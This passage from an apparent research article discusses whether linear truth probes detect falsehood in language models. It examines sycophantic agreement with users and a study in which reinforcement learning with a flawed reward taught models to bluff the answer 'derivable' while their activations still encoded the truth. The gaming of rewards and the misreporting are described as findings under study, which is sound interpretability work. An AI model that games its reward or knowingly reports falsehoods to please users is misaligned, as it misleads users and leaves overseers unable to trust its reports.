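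That could mean the model has come to accept the claim by the time it answers, or that it represents agreeing with a user as something other than making a false statement, much as an actor reciting a script isn't lying. In either case, a probe fitted on ordinary facts would miss many sycophantic answers in a chat model, and a researcher who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the model believed those answers.

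A probe trained on sycophantic answers detects them well, and so does one trained on all the kinds of falsehood together, so the information is still present. But such a probe may detect agreement with the user rather than falsehood. Ying and colleagues also found that steering along the direction common to all the datasets slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one dataset improved them. The model may not use the common direction to produce its answers.

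The comparison can't show how much of the change came from preference training, since the chat models also went through supervised fine-tuning. And the base models may have given the user's answer only because it fitted the text.

### Reinforcement learning without preferences

Training can separate what a model outputs from what its activations encode, even when the training doesn't involve anyone's preferences. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models on a logic task. The model must answer whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules, and a program checks the proof that comes with the answer. The researchers deliberately introduced a flaw by also rewarding the answer "derivable" when the model gave no valid proof.

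If this unproved answer pays b, and a correct demonstration that the conclusion does *not* follow pays r, honesty should win in the long run when

p × r > b

where p is the model's success rate at producing such demonstrations. One starting model succeeded 77% of the time. With b and r both equal to 1, an honest attempt would earn 0.77 on average and the bluff would always earn 1. When bluffing paid clearly better, models learned to answer "derivable" almost every time.

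The researchers fitted a probe before the reinforcement learning and kept it fixed. In the ten models that ended up bluffing, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models' activations still separated derivable conclusions from underivable ones. But with its original cutoff, the probe labelled between 55% and 98% of the underivable cases as derivable, just as the models did. In the models that stayed honest or returned to honesty, the probe with that cutoff was right at least 91% of the time.

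This matches the third row of the table of invented vectors, where tuning shifts the scores but keeps their order. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the bluffing models still represent the truth and have stopped reporting it. The order of the scores supports this conclusion, but we would also expect the shift if the models had become more inclined to treat underivable conclusions as derivable.

The probe may track a mix of the truth and the answer the model is about to give, which could explain both results. If the model mostly answered correctly when the researchers fitted the probe, the two would usually have matched, so the probe could have picked up both. After preference training, the part that tracks the answer would move towards "derivable" in every case, while the part that tracks the truth would keep the two groups apart. Researchers could check this by fitting the probe on cases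 the starting model gets wrong as well as cases it gets right.

A probe fitted before reinforcement learning may fail afterward even if the information is still in the model. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Nabi (2026) in which training with the same algorithm rotated the direction of a refitted probe without reducing its accuracy.

The same precautions would apply to Olmo 3, whose supervised and DPO checkpoints differ in how readily they yield to a user's pressure. A researcher could fit a truth probe on the supervised checkpoint, using questions that include some it gets wrong, and then apply the probe to both checkpoints while a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The researcher should probe the user's claim and the model's reply separately, since preference tuning may change how the model represents one and not the other.
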